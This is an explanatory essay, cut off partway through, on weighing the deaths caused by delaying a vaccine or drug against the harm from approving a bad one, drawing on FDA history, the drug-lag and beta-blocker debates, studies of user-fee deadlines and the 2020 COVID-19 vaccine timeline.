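# The cost of delaying a pandemic countermeasure against the cost of approving a harmful one

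## What does it mean to approve too early or too late?

A regulator ruling on a vaccine or drug during an epidemic can make two opposite mistakes. It can approve a product that does not work or does more harm than good, or it can keep a good product out of use while people die without it. Guarding harder against either mistake usually makes the other more likely, because the main safeguard is more testing, which takes time. Economists, statisticians and health officials disagree about how much weight each mistake deserves.

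Suppose a vaccine has just passed its main trial. Far fewer people fell ill in the vaccinated group than in the comparison group, and doctors have seen no serious side effects. But most of the volunteers had their last dose only a few weeks ago, and the disease is killing several hundred people a day. If the regulator waits another month, it will learn more from the trial about any harm that is slow to appear, but some of the people who die during that month would have lived if vaccination had started at once.

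The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar question in October 2020, before it had authorized any COVID-19 vaccine. It required a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, which meant observing at least half of the vaccinated volunteers for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), two officials from the agency's vaccine office, defended this rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They argued that harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. The second month also gives an early hint of whether protection fades. They conceded that there were reasons to wait longer, since some of the vaccines used technologies new to licensed vaccines and the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine. They still supported two months because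 of the long experience with vaccine side effects, the pandemic itself, and the large benefit that a vaccine would have to show. The rule was a judgment about how long it was worth waiting to learn more, and their article doesn't estimate how many deaths would result from waiting longer or from authorizing a harmful vaccine.

### Countermeasures, trials and two kinds of permission

A medical countermeasure here means a vaccine, drug or other medical product used against an epidemic or a biological attack. FDA's *What are Medical Countermeasures?* defines the term more broadly to include products used against chemical and nuclear threats, and equipment such as ventilators and diagnostic tests.

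FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* describes the three phases of human trials that vaccines normally go through. In phase 1, researchers give a small number of healthy people increasing doses and look for safety problems and an immune response. In phase 2, they test various doses on hundreds of people. In phase 3, they give thousands of people (tens of thousands for COVID-19) either the vaccine or a control such as a placebo, and compare how many in each group fall ill. The trial's planners can schedule an interim analysis, in which an independent board reviews the results before the trial ends. If the vaccine has met its target by then, the manufacturer can apply for permission immediately, while follow-up continues.

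Researchers cannot test the efficacy of some countermeasures in people. For example, they cannot ethically expose volunteers to a bioweapon to test an antidote. In such cases, the FDA may approve the product based on well-controlled animal studies if the results show that it is reasonably likely to benefit humans, but the developer must still demonstrate that it is safe in people.

Full approval is the ordinary permission to sell a product. To receive it, a vaccine must be "safe, pure, potent", as FDA official Peter Marks put it in his slides *EUA of Vaccines* (2021), and the agency looks for evidence from adequate and well-controlled trials. For decades it usually required two such trials for a new drug. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced on the agency's behalf that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can come from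 animal models or related drugs, for example, would now normally be enough. The law firm Gibson Dunn points out in *One and Done* that this required no change to the statute, because Congress had allowed approval on a single trial since 1997. Officials can therefore revise part of the ordinary standard at their own discretion.

Emergency use authorization is US permission to use a product in a declared emergency on less evidence than full approval needs. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets the criteria. The health secretary must conclude that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists. The evidence must include data from controlled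 trials only "if available", so the law does not strictly require a phase 3 trial. The emergency also does not need to have happened yet. For example, ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, rests on the defense secretary's finding that a military emergency, or a significant potential for one, exists.

Recipients must be told that the product has only emergency authorization, what the known risks are and how much remains unknown, and that they may refuse it. The secretary can limit who may receive it, and can revoke the authorization if the criteria are no longer met or if public health requires it. The authorization also ends when the emergency declaration behind it ends. In June 2026 the secretary decided to end the COVID-19 declaration for drugs and biological products. According to FDA's *Emergency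 Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*, the authorizations listed there that depend on that declaration will end on June 29, 2027.

The evidence required for emergency use can vary. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA went well beyond the legal minimum, which is that a product "may be effective". It asked for phase 3 results, a median of two months of follow-up, and well over 3,000 vaccine recipients whom doctors had followed for serious side effects for at least a month. Much of the argument about delay concerns the gap between the legal minimum and what officials chose to demand.

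### Four outcomes

A product is either good or not, and the regulator either allows its use or holds it back. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay highly critical of the agency, sets out these four combinations in a similar grid.

| | Let into use | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Works and is safe enough** | Correct approval. A few recipients may still suffer side effects. | Costly delay. People fall ill or die who would have been protected, and hardly any of them can be identified. |
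| **Does not work, or does net harm** | False approval. The product injures some recipients, or leaves them relying on protection they do not have. | Correct refusal. No patient is worse off; the developer loses its investment. |

The bottom row covers both vaccines that injure people and vaccines that do nothing. The harm from an ineffective vaccine is less obvious, but it can lead people to skip other precautions and can hinder something better. Krause and Gruber noted that testing later, possibly superior vaccines depends on keeping some volunteers on placebo, which becomes harder once a vaccine is in general use.

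The difference also matters for reading trial results. A trial's significance level is the chance, fixed in advance, that it passes a product with no effect. A level of 2.5 percent does not mean a 2.5 percent risk of approving something bad. The calculation assumes the product is useless, so it doesn't give the probability that a product which passed is useless. As *p-values and Type I Errors are Not the Probabilities We Need* points out, it also leaves aside the possibility that the treatment makes patients worse.

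Critics of the FDA often add that the error of approving a bad drug corrects itself, unlike the error of withholding a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that a bad drug leads to injuries, complaints, lost reputation and lawsuits, while nobody notices when a good drug never arrives. That is plausible for a product that injures people quickly and recognizably, but it fits useless products badly. *p-values and Type I Errors are Not the Probabilities We Need* takes nearly the opposite view of those: a treatment that regulators judged ineffective can get another chance when better data arrive, but a safe, useless drug is hard to remove once it is on the market. Correction is also slow to help in a mass vaccination campaign, because millions of healthy people may have been injected before the first warning, and they cannot stop treatment partway as they could with a course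 of pills.

### Rejected, late, or never developed

"Delay" is often used for three separate losses. In *FDA Policies Kill* (2018), the economist Walter Williams combines two of them in one definition, which covers "the rejection or delayed approval" of a safe and effective drug.

If the regulator rejects a good product, patients lose its whole benefit for as long as the refusal stands. If approval merely comes late, the loss has an end date, and one can estimate it by multiplying the number of days of delay by the deaths that each day of waiting causes if the product is good. Williams gives the example of beta blockers, which European doctors were using widely by the mid-1970s to prevent repeat heart attacks. The FDA approved the first one for the US in 1981, saying it might save up to 17,000 lives a year, and Williams concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting. That total fits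 a delay of about six years, but it applies the FDA's upper figure to every year and assumes that American doctors would have prescribed the drug at full scale from the beginning, so it is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

A rejection can also turn into a delay. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that in February 2026 the agency agreed to review an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna that it had earlier declined to consider. Rejections and delays are hard to distinguish partly because nobody knows at the time of a refusal how long it will last.

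The remaining loss happens before a company applies for approval. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that larger trials cost more, so the more the FDA demands, the fewer drugs companies will try to develop. The reasoning is ordinary economics, but Tabarrok offers no data in that piece on how many drugs were never developed for this reason. The number is hard to estimate because it depends on what firms would have invented under other rules. Government money can weaken the effect. During COVID-19, the US government paid for manufacturing capacity at its own risk, which the FDA says gave companies the confidence to invest aggressively.

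Evidence about one of these losses is not evidence about the others. For example, a faster review would not have helped a drug that no company started to develop because the trials were too expensive. When a finished product already has trial results in the middle of an epidemic, the loss at stake is usually lateness, and "costly delay" will mostly refer to that.

### Why "type I" and "type II" cause trouble

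Much of the writing on this subject uses the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error", but writers disagree about which is which. Williams calls over-caution a type I error and approving a dangerous drug a type II error. Tabarrok uses type I for approving a bad drug and type II for failing to approve a good one. *Drug Evaluations* uses the terms as Tabarrok does, and counts approving either an unsafe or an ineffective drug as a type I error. Williams and Tabarrok were both economists at George Mason and were making much the same complaint about the same agency, so a reader who goes from one to the other could easily take the second to be arguing the opposite of what he meant.

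Williams and Tabarrok use "type I error" differently, but neither is simply wrong. In statistics, a type I error means rejecting a null hypothesis (the default assumption being tested) when it is true, and a type II error means failing to reject it when it is false. Which mistake gets which label therefore depends on the default. Wuensch (1994), in *Evaluating the relative seriousness of type I versus type II errors*, gives the example of an imaginary blood-pressure drug that might cause cancer. Researchers first test it on rodents, and the default is that the drug is safe. A type I error here is calling a safe drug dangerous, which is how Williams uses the term. They then test whether the same drug lowers blood pressure, and the default is that it does not. A type I error is now calling a useless drug effective, which is close to Tabarrok's usage.

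The names in the table avoid this. A false approval allows the use of a product that does not work or does net harm, and it helps to say which each time. A costly delay holds back a product that works and is safe enough, while people die for lack of it.

### Counting expected deaths

A regulator needs a common unit to compare the two errors. Wuensch suggests assigning a cost to each kind of error and to collecting more data, then choosing the sample size and threshold that minimize the total. But he notes that a patient whom no existing drug helps, a shareholder in the company, and someone doing well on an older drug would each set these costs differently.

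Counting deaths removes only some of that disagreement. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die if something happened, multiplied by the probability that it happens. A 10 percent chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths.

We can add invented numbers to the earlier example of the vaccine and the extra month of study. If the vaccine is good, each day of waiting leads to 200 deaths, so a 30-day month leads to 6,000. If it is harmful, it will kill 20,000 people before doctors recognize the problem and stop using it. We assume for now that the extra month of study would certainly expose the flaw.

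| Probability that the vaccine is harmful | Expected deaths if approved now | Expected deaths if the regulator waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 | 0.95 × 6,000 = 5,700 |
| 25 percent | 0.25 × 20,000 = 5,000 | 0.75 × 6,000 = 4,500 |

If the vaccine has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, the regulator should approve it, even though a harmful vaccine would kill more than three times as many people as the month's delay. If the chance is 25 percent, waiting is slightly better. The break-even probability, at which the two choices have the same expected deaths, is between 5 and 25 percent.

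The case for waiting depends on how likely the study is to find the flaw, and the comparison so far has assumed that it certainly will. If a month of study has only an even chance of finding the flaw, a harmful vaccine still goes into use half the time, a month later, and kills the same 20,000 people. At a 25 percent chance that the vaccine is harmful, this raises the expected deaths from waiting by 2,500, to 7,000. Approving at once leads to 5,000 expected deaths, so it is the better choice again.

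A count of deaths leaves out nonfatal injuries and damage to public trust. One of Krause and Gruber's main concerns was that authorizing a COVID-19 vaccine too soon would reduce confidence in vaccines generally. The count could include later deaths among people who refuse vaccination as a result, but that number would be close to a guess.

Still, the arithmetic gives a standard for judging real decisions, and it matters to two disputes. The first is whether officials tend to delay approval more than the expected deaths would justify. The second is what officials should do when they have reason to distrust the product's designer, whether a person, a firm or an AI system. Distrust raises the probability that the product is harmful, which favors waiting. But a designer who wants to hide a flaw may also hide it from the extra month of tests, which would make waiting less useful.

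## Do regulators give too much weight to the harms people can see?

Many of the FDA's critics believe that its officials delay good products for longer than the expected deaths would justify. They argue that the public punishes officials for approving a bad drug but hardly notices when a good one comes late. Some have also tried to count the people who died waiting. There is fairly good evidence that officials have reason to fear approving a bad drug. The evidence that their caution kills more people than it saves is weaker, and most of it concerns ordinary drugs from the 1960s to the 1990s.

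### The argument from blame

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* illustrates the argument with an imaginary child, Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television reporters show him in his hospital bed, and if he dies they interview his parents. Viewers blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. But suppose Tommy dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured. His parents and his doctor probably don't know the drug exists. If they do ask about it, the FDA can say that it must first settle the safety questions, and few outsiders can dispute that.

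Even well-informed parents could rarely be sure whether a delay had harmed their child. If a drug would prevent a third of the deaths from a disease, a third of the people who die waiting for it would have lived, but nobody can tell which ones. Alex Tabarrok calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard", and in Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) he argues that people's failure to see them biases decisions toward delay. He also cites the economist Casey Mulligan's point that people without a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools and canceling medical appointments, which may be harmful or useless and which nobody has to test before using.

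A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to ask for more data. In the previous section's hypothetical example, with a 5 percent chance that the vaccine was harmful, approving it at once led to 1,000 expected deaths and waiting a month led to 5,700. An official who gives every death equal weight would approve it at once. But if the official expects six times as much blame for each death from the vaccine as for each death from waiting, the 1,000 deaths count as 6,000, and the official waits because that is more than 5,700.

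This account can be true without anyone being malicious or stupid. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Econlib quotes, wrote that FDA staff are "doing the best they can" given what the public demands of them.

If officials delay approvals because they fear blame, they should move faster when the people waiting know they are waiting and can complain. The FDA's response to AIDS fits this prediction. Patients knew their diagnosis, followed the trials, and organized. In October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says in *Deadly Overcaution* that this was the first time the agency's victims had confronted it as a group. During the crisis the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 107 days, when the average review took more than two years, and it gave patients easier access to experimental drugs. The institute credits the patients'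 political power and doubts that people with most other diseases could have achieved as much.

An epidemic may also make the harm of delay easier to see, because news outlets report the death toll every day. In Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), Tabarrok wrote that COVID-19 had made the deaths caused by delay visible, and quoted a *New York Times* column by Ezra Klein that blamed the FDA for being slow on home tests. So an argument that economists developed for ordinary drugs may be weaker for a pandemic vaccine. Still, a daily death toll doesn't identify the people an earlier decision would have saved.

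### What officials said about the pressure

The best-known testimony comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976. In a remark that The Patriot Post (2011) dates to 1974, he said he was "unable to find a single instance where a Congressional committee investigated the failure" of the agency to approve a new drug, but that hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count. He said Congress would probably investigate the agency and the individuals involved if the agency settled a controversy by approving a drug, but no inquiry would follow if it rejected the drug.

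Schmidt led the FDA while Senator Kennedy was investigating whether its reviewers were biased in favor of industry, according to Citeline's *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)*. He therefore knew the pressure he described firsthand, but he also had a motive to complain about it. His remark was about how Congress behaved, and he gave no measurement of how much longer reviewers took as a result.

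This pattern soon changed. In 1979 Congress held hearings on the late arrival of new drugs in the United States. The hearings prompted the FDA to set up a faster track for important drugs, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985). Congress evidently came to care about delay, but only after nearly two decades of complaints from doctors and economists.

The essay about Tommy quotes an account by Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s he headed the team that reviewed human insulin made by genetic engineering. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug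 so quickly."

This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the supervisor had no doubts about the drug. But it is Miller's recollection of one conversation, and he was a prominent critic of the agency by the time he published it. The FDA also approved the insulin quickly, in October 1982, about five months after the company applied. Miller says the anecdote is representative, and he traces reviewers' fear of embarrassment to cases such as the 1976 swine flu vaccine, but one story can't show how often that fear delayed a drug, or for how long.

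### A bias that needs no hearings

Officials might lean toward delay even if Congress and the press ignored them, because people tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal or greater harm they allow by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept.

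Anyone who only wanted to minimize deaths would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a lower limit. Their average limit was about 5 in 10,000, so they would let roughly two children die of flu to avoid one death from the vaccine. The same reluctance appeared when participants imagined making policy for many children rather than deciding for their own.

These choices were hypothetical, and the people making them weren't regulators. The FDA decides with the help of statisticians and outside committees, which may weaken the bias. Psychologists have also described an identifiable-victim effect, in which people are more willing to help a particular person than an anonymous member of a group. Both tendencies would make a vaccine injury weigh more than a death from the disease, the first because the official caused the injury and the second because everyone can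 see who suffered it.

The experiment also provides a partial defense of regulators. If most of the public would rather accept two deaths from a disease than one from a vaccine, an official who delays approval may be doing what the public wants. Whether officials should follow that preference is an ethical question that can't be settled by counting deaths.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Defenders of a cautious FDA usually begin with thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and eventually in more than 40 countries. The FDA received an application to approve it in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and in 1961 news came from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey received a presidential medal for withholding approval. Gieringer puts the number of affected babies at about 10,000 worldwide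 and estimates that US approval might have added 10,000 to 19,000 casualties.

Her caution prevented a disaster, but it worked because other countries had been less cautious. Gieringer notes that researchers failed to reproduce thalidomide's effects in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, even in the most commonly used laboratory species, so more laboratory work might well have missed the danger. Doctors found it because pregnant women in Europe took the drug. A regulator can learn a great deal by waiting for other countries' experience, but only if some countries approve the drug first.

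Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Until then the FDA had judged new drugs on safety alone, and an application was approved automatically unless the agency objected. The amendments also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, required the FDA to approve each drug before it went on sale, and gave the agency much more control over human trials. As *Deadly Overcaution* points out, the old safety review had been enough to keep thalidomide off the American market.

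The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of these amendments in 1973. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay by critics of the agency reprinted by Marotta On Money, describes his method. He built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, based mainly on the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The model predicted that without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but they actually introduced an average of 16. Peltzman also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, which suggested that the law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones. According to Gieringer's summary, Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost consumers $350 million to $450 million and provided $100 million in benefits.

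The weakness of Peltzman's model is that it attributes to the law almost any change after 1962 that market size doesn't explain. Gieringer broadly agreed with Peltzman's conclusion but raised several objections. The decline in new drugs had begun some months before the amendments took effect, and other countries saw a similar one. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Finally, Peltzman inferred a drug's value from its sales, but worthless and even harmful patent medicines had often been extremely lucrative.

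Despite these objections, there is reasonable evidence that regulation reduced the introduction of new drugs, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The economist Steven Wiggins used only data from the 1970s and still concluded that regulation had cut introductions by 60 percent. However, these studies mostly measure drugs that companies never brought to market, not delays to finished ones.

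### The drug lag

International comparisons come closer to measuring delay. By the late 1960s, many drugs were reaching patients in Europe well before patients in the United States, and critics began to call this gap the "drug lag". Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979) compared the United States with Britain in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. When both countries introduced a drug, Britain was first about twice as often as the United States. The United States was the 51st country to approve rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug.

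The gap persisted into the 1980s. *Deadly Overcaution* reports that 114 of 204 new drugs introduced in the United States from 1977 to 1987 had been available in Britain first, by an average of more than five years. Only 41 of the 186 drugs introduced in Britain had been available in the United States first, by an average of two and a half years.

The essay that Marotta On Money reprints concludes that the lag did not make Americans' drugs safer. It cites a comparison of how often regulators later withdrew drugs for safety reasons, which was about 3 percent of approvals in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain. These figures suggest that the lag added little safety, but a withdrawal rate counts drugs rather than patients, so a drug that injured a dozen people counts the same as one that injured thousands.

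American caution did avoid some harm. The heart drug practolol, a beta blocker, went on sale in Britain but not in the United States. Gieringer lists about 1,000 casualties from practolol in Britain between 1969 and 1975. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call it the first British drug disaster after thalidomide.

The lag later disappeared. According to the essay on Marotta On Money's site, the FDA trailed its counterparts in Britain, France, Spain and Germany from about 1970 to 1993 and then improved. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, found that for reviews completed between 2001 and 2010, the median total review took 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the European Medicines Agency.

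Fear of blame alone doesn't easily explain this reversal. American officials still faced Congress and the press in the 2000s, yet they had become faster than the Europeans at reviewing drugs. Money and deadlines must matter as well. But the FDA could still be too cautious. European officials can fear blame too, so both regulators might be too slow at about a year each.

### How many people died waiting for beta blockers?

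Critics of the FDA cite beta blockers more than almost any other drugs, and the case shows how one delay can produce very different death tolls. The agency approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, but only for limited uses. In November 1981 it approved another, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks, based on a study published seven months earlier. It estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year.

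Gieringer multiplied those figures by the length of the delay, as Williams later did with a higher one.

| Estimate | Lives saved per year | Delay counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, from the timolol study to approval | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 months | about 4,000 to 5,800 |
| Gieringer, from the earlier evidence of 1974 | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 years | about 45,000 to 70,000 |
| Williams, from wide European use in the mid-1970s | up to 17,000 | about 6 years | up to 100,000 |

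Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the starting date. Wardell thought that by 1974 there was already clinical evidence that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks. If that evidence was good enough, the next seven years were a harmful delay. Otherwise, part of that time went into getting the proof that any careful regulator would have wanted, and the smaller estimate is fairer. Gieringer also acknowledges that doctors could legally have prescribed propranolol for this purpose, since it was already on the market. He says that they were usually reluctant to use drugs for unapproved purposes, but any who did prescribe it would reduce the death toll.

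Wardell estimated that practolol, the drug that had injured people in Britain, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. A patient who has just survived a heart attack might reasonably accept a drug with known toxic effects if it greatly improves the chance of surviving the next year. Someone with a milder complaint might be better off without it. It could therefore be a mistake both to approve practolol for everyone and to withhold it from heart attack patients.

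Donald Kennedy, a later FDA commissioner, defended the delay on other grounds. The agency had suspected that some beta blockers caused tumors and had required long-term animal studies before wide use. In a passage quoted in *Deadly Overcaution*, he said this had spared American patients a potentially dangerous exposure, but he did not estimate how many deaths beta blockers might have prevented in the meantime. One would expect this omission if the blame argument were correct, although a sincere worry about cancer in people who would take the drug for years could also explain the policy.

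Gieringer also estimated how many lives are lost when new drugs in general are delayed. He started from the fall in US death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and tuberculosis, and attributed part of it, between 50 and 102 deaths per 100,000 people, to new drugs. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's improvement would have too, and 37,000 to 76,000 lives would have been lost per decade. He then adjusted this for review times of 8 to 19 months, left out tuberculosis at the low end, and arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. He compared this with the casualties that the FDA had prevented by being stricter than foreign regulators, which he estimated at 5,000 per decade, or 10,000 in a bad case.

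Gieringer called the underlying figures "best guess" estimates, based on mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts. He also noted that most of the drugs behind the fall in death rates came out before 1962, when reviews were fairly short. His total is therefore a projection of how many people would die because of long reviews if later drugs were as valuable as the antibiotics and blood pressure drugs of the 1950s, rather than a count of people who died because of FDA delay. He also counts the entire review as delay, including the time any regulator would need to read an application. Even so, his lowest estimate of deaths from delay is about twice his highest estimate of the casualties avoided, and those casualties include people who survived. The result favors faster approval, but rejecting a few of his assumptions could reverse it at the low end.

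### What happened when reviews became faster

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid fees to the FDA and the agency committed to deadlines for its decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Researchers could now study the effects of faster reviews instead of guessing at them.

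Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the act had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. A life-year is one additional year of life for one person. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 life-years, so by their estimates the benefit was at least three times as large as the harm.

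That wide margin depends on how they measured each side. They inferred the value of earlier access from drug sales and then converted dollars into life-years, so Gieringer's objection to Peltzman, that people can spend heavily on a drug that does them little good, applies here too. On the other side, the 56,000 life-years include harm from drugs that a slower review might also have approved, but exclude harm from drugs that stayed on the market. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), a summary of the study, adds that the calculations lump all types of drugs together, and that the evidence about the FDA's own policies is too thin to meet the standard for approving a drug.

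In a VoxEU article, members of the research team argued that a net gain from the act would mean the FDA had previously leaned too far toward safety. This doesn't quite follow, because a shortage of staff can delay applications even when officials aren't being too cautious. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. If reviews became faster because the FDA could afford more staff, patients could have gained without any change in how officials weighed the two errors.

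Deadlines may also do harm. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They checked which ones the agency later withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious kind. They reported safety problems in 14 percent of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of the others.

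The FDA found errors in the study's data. Carpenter corrected the figures but maintained that the agency's own records were wrong too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5 percent of 226 others (about 11), so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the comparison.

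Reviewers may have rushed their decisions as the deadline approached, which would explain the difference. Or they may have approved the easy cases early, so that the drugs still under review near the deadline were the more worrying ones. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, denied that reviewers rushed and told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug if it wasn't ready. Carpenter himself said that nobody could point to a single drug and claim that another two months would have made the difference.

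Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked deadlines to safety problems after approval. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the paper's data contained clear errors and that it left out obvious alternative explanations. When they used cleaner data and included those factors, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter also had his earlier findings to defend.

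Even if Carpenter was right about deadlines, faster review may still have saved more people than it killed. A drug with a black box warning can still do far more good than harm. Shorter reviews may also have helped patients on average, even if officials made some bad decisions in the last few weeks before a deadline. But his findings count against the idea that officials always put their own protection first. If they cared only about blame for side effects, a deadline wouldn't push them into approving a doubtful drug, because they could refuse it.

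### Is caution only self-protection?

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation among scientists, doctors, companies, politicians and patients, and that officials try to protect that reputation. A drug that proves dangerous after approval embarrasses them because it suggests that their review failed. A reputation for heartless delay can also hurt them. In an earlier study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient organizations and more press coverage.

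This is partly the blame argument with more people assigning blame. But it allows for pressure toward either approval or delay, which fits the history better. It explains both the quick approval of AZT and the long wait for beta blockers. It also suggests that delay should be worst for diseases whose sufferers are poor, scattered or unaware that a treatment exists.

A good reputation is also useful to the public. If doctors and patients trust the FDA's approval, they may take up a new drug faster. Gieringer, a critic of the agency, conceded that delay might increase confidence in new drugs and help them reach more people once approved. The argument is stronger for vaccines, because healthy people have to volunteer for them, and it was one of Krause and Gruber's reasons for their two-month rule. So a delay that leads to some deaths might prevent others later. The number prevented is hard to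 estimate, and the argument can easily become an excuse for delay. Gieringer noted that it doesn't apply when the delay comes from inefficiency.

Many economists doubt that caution does more good than harm. *Quotations*, a collection by critics of the FDA, lists 35 economists who favor making it easier to get drugs or devices approved. It isn't a survey, so it can't show what share of the profession agrees. RAPS reports on an article by Zettler, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues that defends the requirement to prove effectiveness before approval. They argue that existing rules are already flexible, and that people who propose weakening the requirement overlook how poor the evidence gathered after approval can be. Fernandez Lynch thought such proposals might succeed with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House. If so, officials would face political pressure to approve drugs sooner,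 the opposite of the pressure Schmidt described.

### Vaccine deaths and the FDA in 2025 and 2026

Recent FDA decisions on vaccines don't fully fit either account. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, who headed the agency's vaccine center, told his staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccination had killed at least 10 children. He based this on a review of reported deaths and announced plans for stricter vaccine regulation. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that FDA staff had already examined the reports and reached different conclusions, and that substantial evidence showed vaccination could protect children from severe illness.

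Investigators can examine the ten deaths one at a time, but no comparable list exists of children whom the vaccine kept alive or out of the hospital. Tabarrok worries about this imbalance, though here it concerns a vaccine already in use rather than one awaiting approval. Even if all ten deaths were correctly attributed to the vaccine, judging whether vaccinating children was a mistake would also require knowing how many children would have died without it, and how that number differed between healthy children and those with other illnesses.

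Fear of blame poorly explains the FDA's other choices in the same period. Within a few months, Prasad and commissioner Marty Makary cut the usual requirement for new drugs from two main trials to one, and the agency reversed its refusal to review Moderna's flu vaccine. An official who feared only being blamed for side effects would have little reason to relax the rules for drugs while tightening them for vaccines. Officials' beliefs about a kind of product, and their political superiors' wishes, can evidently matter as much as the general pressure to avoid visible harm.

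## Where did the time go before COVID-19 vaccines were authorized?

The first American to receive a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial got it on December 14, 2020, about 48 weeks after Moderna finished designing its own vaccine. The large trials began about 28 weeks after that design was finished, and the first results came about 15 weeks later. Vaccination outside trials started only five weeks after the results, and the FDA's rules and review took up most of that time. Critics who think the vaccines could have arrived months earlier therefore have to argue that the trials should have started sooner or taken a different form.

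| Step in 2020 | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna | What mostly filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January | January 13 | |
| First human trial | April | March | Science: making and checking the first batches |
| Large trial begins | July 27 | July 27 | Science and company choice: finding a dose, comparing candidates |
| First results | November 9 | November 16 | Science: waiting for volunteers to fall ill. Also company choice, for Pfizer |
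| Application to the FDA | November 20 | November 30 | The regulator's rule on safety follow-up, then paperwork |
| FDA's advisers meet | December 10 | December 17 | The regulator's review |
| Authorization | December 11 | December 18 | The regulator's review |
| First US doses outside trials | December 14 | December 21 | Supply and shipping |

Moderna had a small first batch of its vaccine only a month after the design was finished (Talking Points Memo, 2021), but nobody yet knew whether it worked, what dose to give, or whether it was safe. The early design date has still encouraged a belief that the vaccine existed all along.

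The large trials then took months because researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech had enrolled 43,538 people by early November, and 38,955 of them had received their second dose, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *'Great day for science and humanity'*. The companies planned to finish the analysis when 164 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19.

### The two-month rule

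The FDA asked for at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, as well as a median of two months of safety follow-up, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. Researchers can compare severe cases in the placebo and vaccinated groups to check whether a vaccine makes later infections worse.

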